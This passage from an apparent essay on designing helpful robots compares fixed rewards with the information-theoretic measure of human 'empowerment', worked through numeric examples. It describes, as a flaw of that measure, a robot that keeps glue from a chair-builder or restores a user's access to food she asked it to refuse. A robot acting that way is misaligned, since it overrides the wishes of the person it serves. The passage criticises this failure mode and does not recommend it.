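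A designer who fixes the height at 90 has also chosen how to weigh Ana's interests against Ben's, so a stated reward doesn't avoid that decision. But neither of them can shift the height by exaggerating, which is an advantage where people's interests conflict. Some claims may also deserve a veto instead of a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this for copyright holders whose work an AI system might copy. Someone whose fingers are beside the panel has at least as good a claim to a veto over how fast it moves, and a designer can set that as a fixed speed limit.

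### Keeping her options open

A robot might also help without inferring a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant should stay neutral and *empower* her to choose, and they cite work by Du and colleagues from 2020. In its standard technical sense, a person's *empowerment* measures how much her actions can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

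Here A is what she does over the next few steps, S′ is the state that results, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits we would learn about her actions by seeing the result. The maximum is over every way p(a) of choosing her actions, so the measure doesn't depend on what she wants. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. If a robot moves a box out of a corridor so that she can get to four rooms instead of two, it raises her empowerment from 1 bit to 2.

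Empowerment also depends on reliability. Suppose she is reaching for one of two cups, and a tremor makes her hand go to the wrong one 10% of the time. Her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If an arm steadies her so that she misses only 1% of the time, it rises to 0.92 bits. The arm has helped without guessing which cup she wanted. It needs a model of what she can do, but it can't mistake a slip for a preference. Making her easier to please also wouldn't increase her empowerment.

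A person does not always want more options. If she is building a chair, each joint she glues leaves fewer things she can make from the parts, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to keep the glue away from her. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Alice wants fewer options, but this robot would restore her access to the food.

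The measure also depends on which states the designer treats as different. A robot could raise it by spreading out twenty identical screws that a person can arrange in countless useless ways. Taking the guard off a saw may also raise it by letting her make more kinds of cut, even though some could injure her. If Ana and Ben share the only workbench, clearing it for Ana takes it away from Ben, so the designer again needs a welfare function.

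Empowerment is itself a reward that a designer writes down in advance, and it covers only the ability of the person being helped to affect the world. It is most useful while she is undecided or the robot has little idea what she is doing. Once she asks for the glue, her request is better evidence of how to help.
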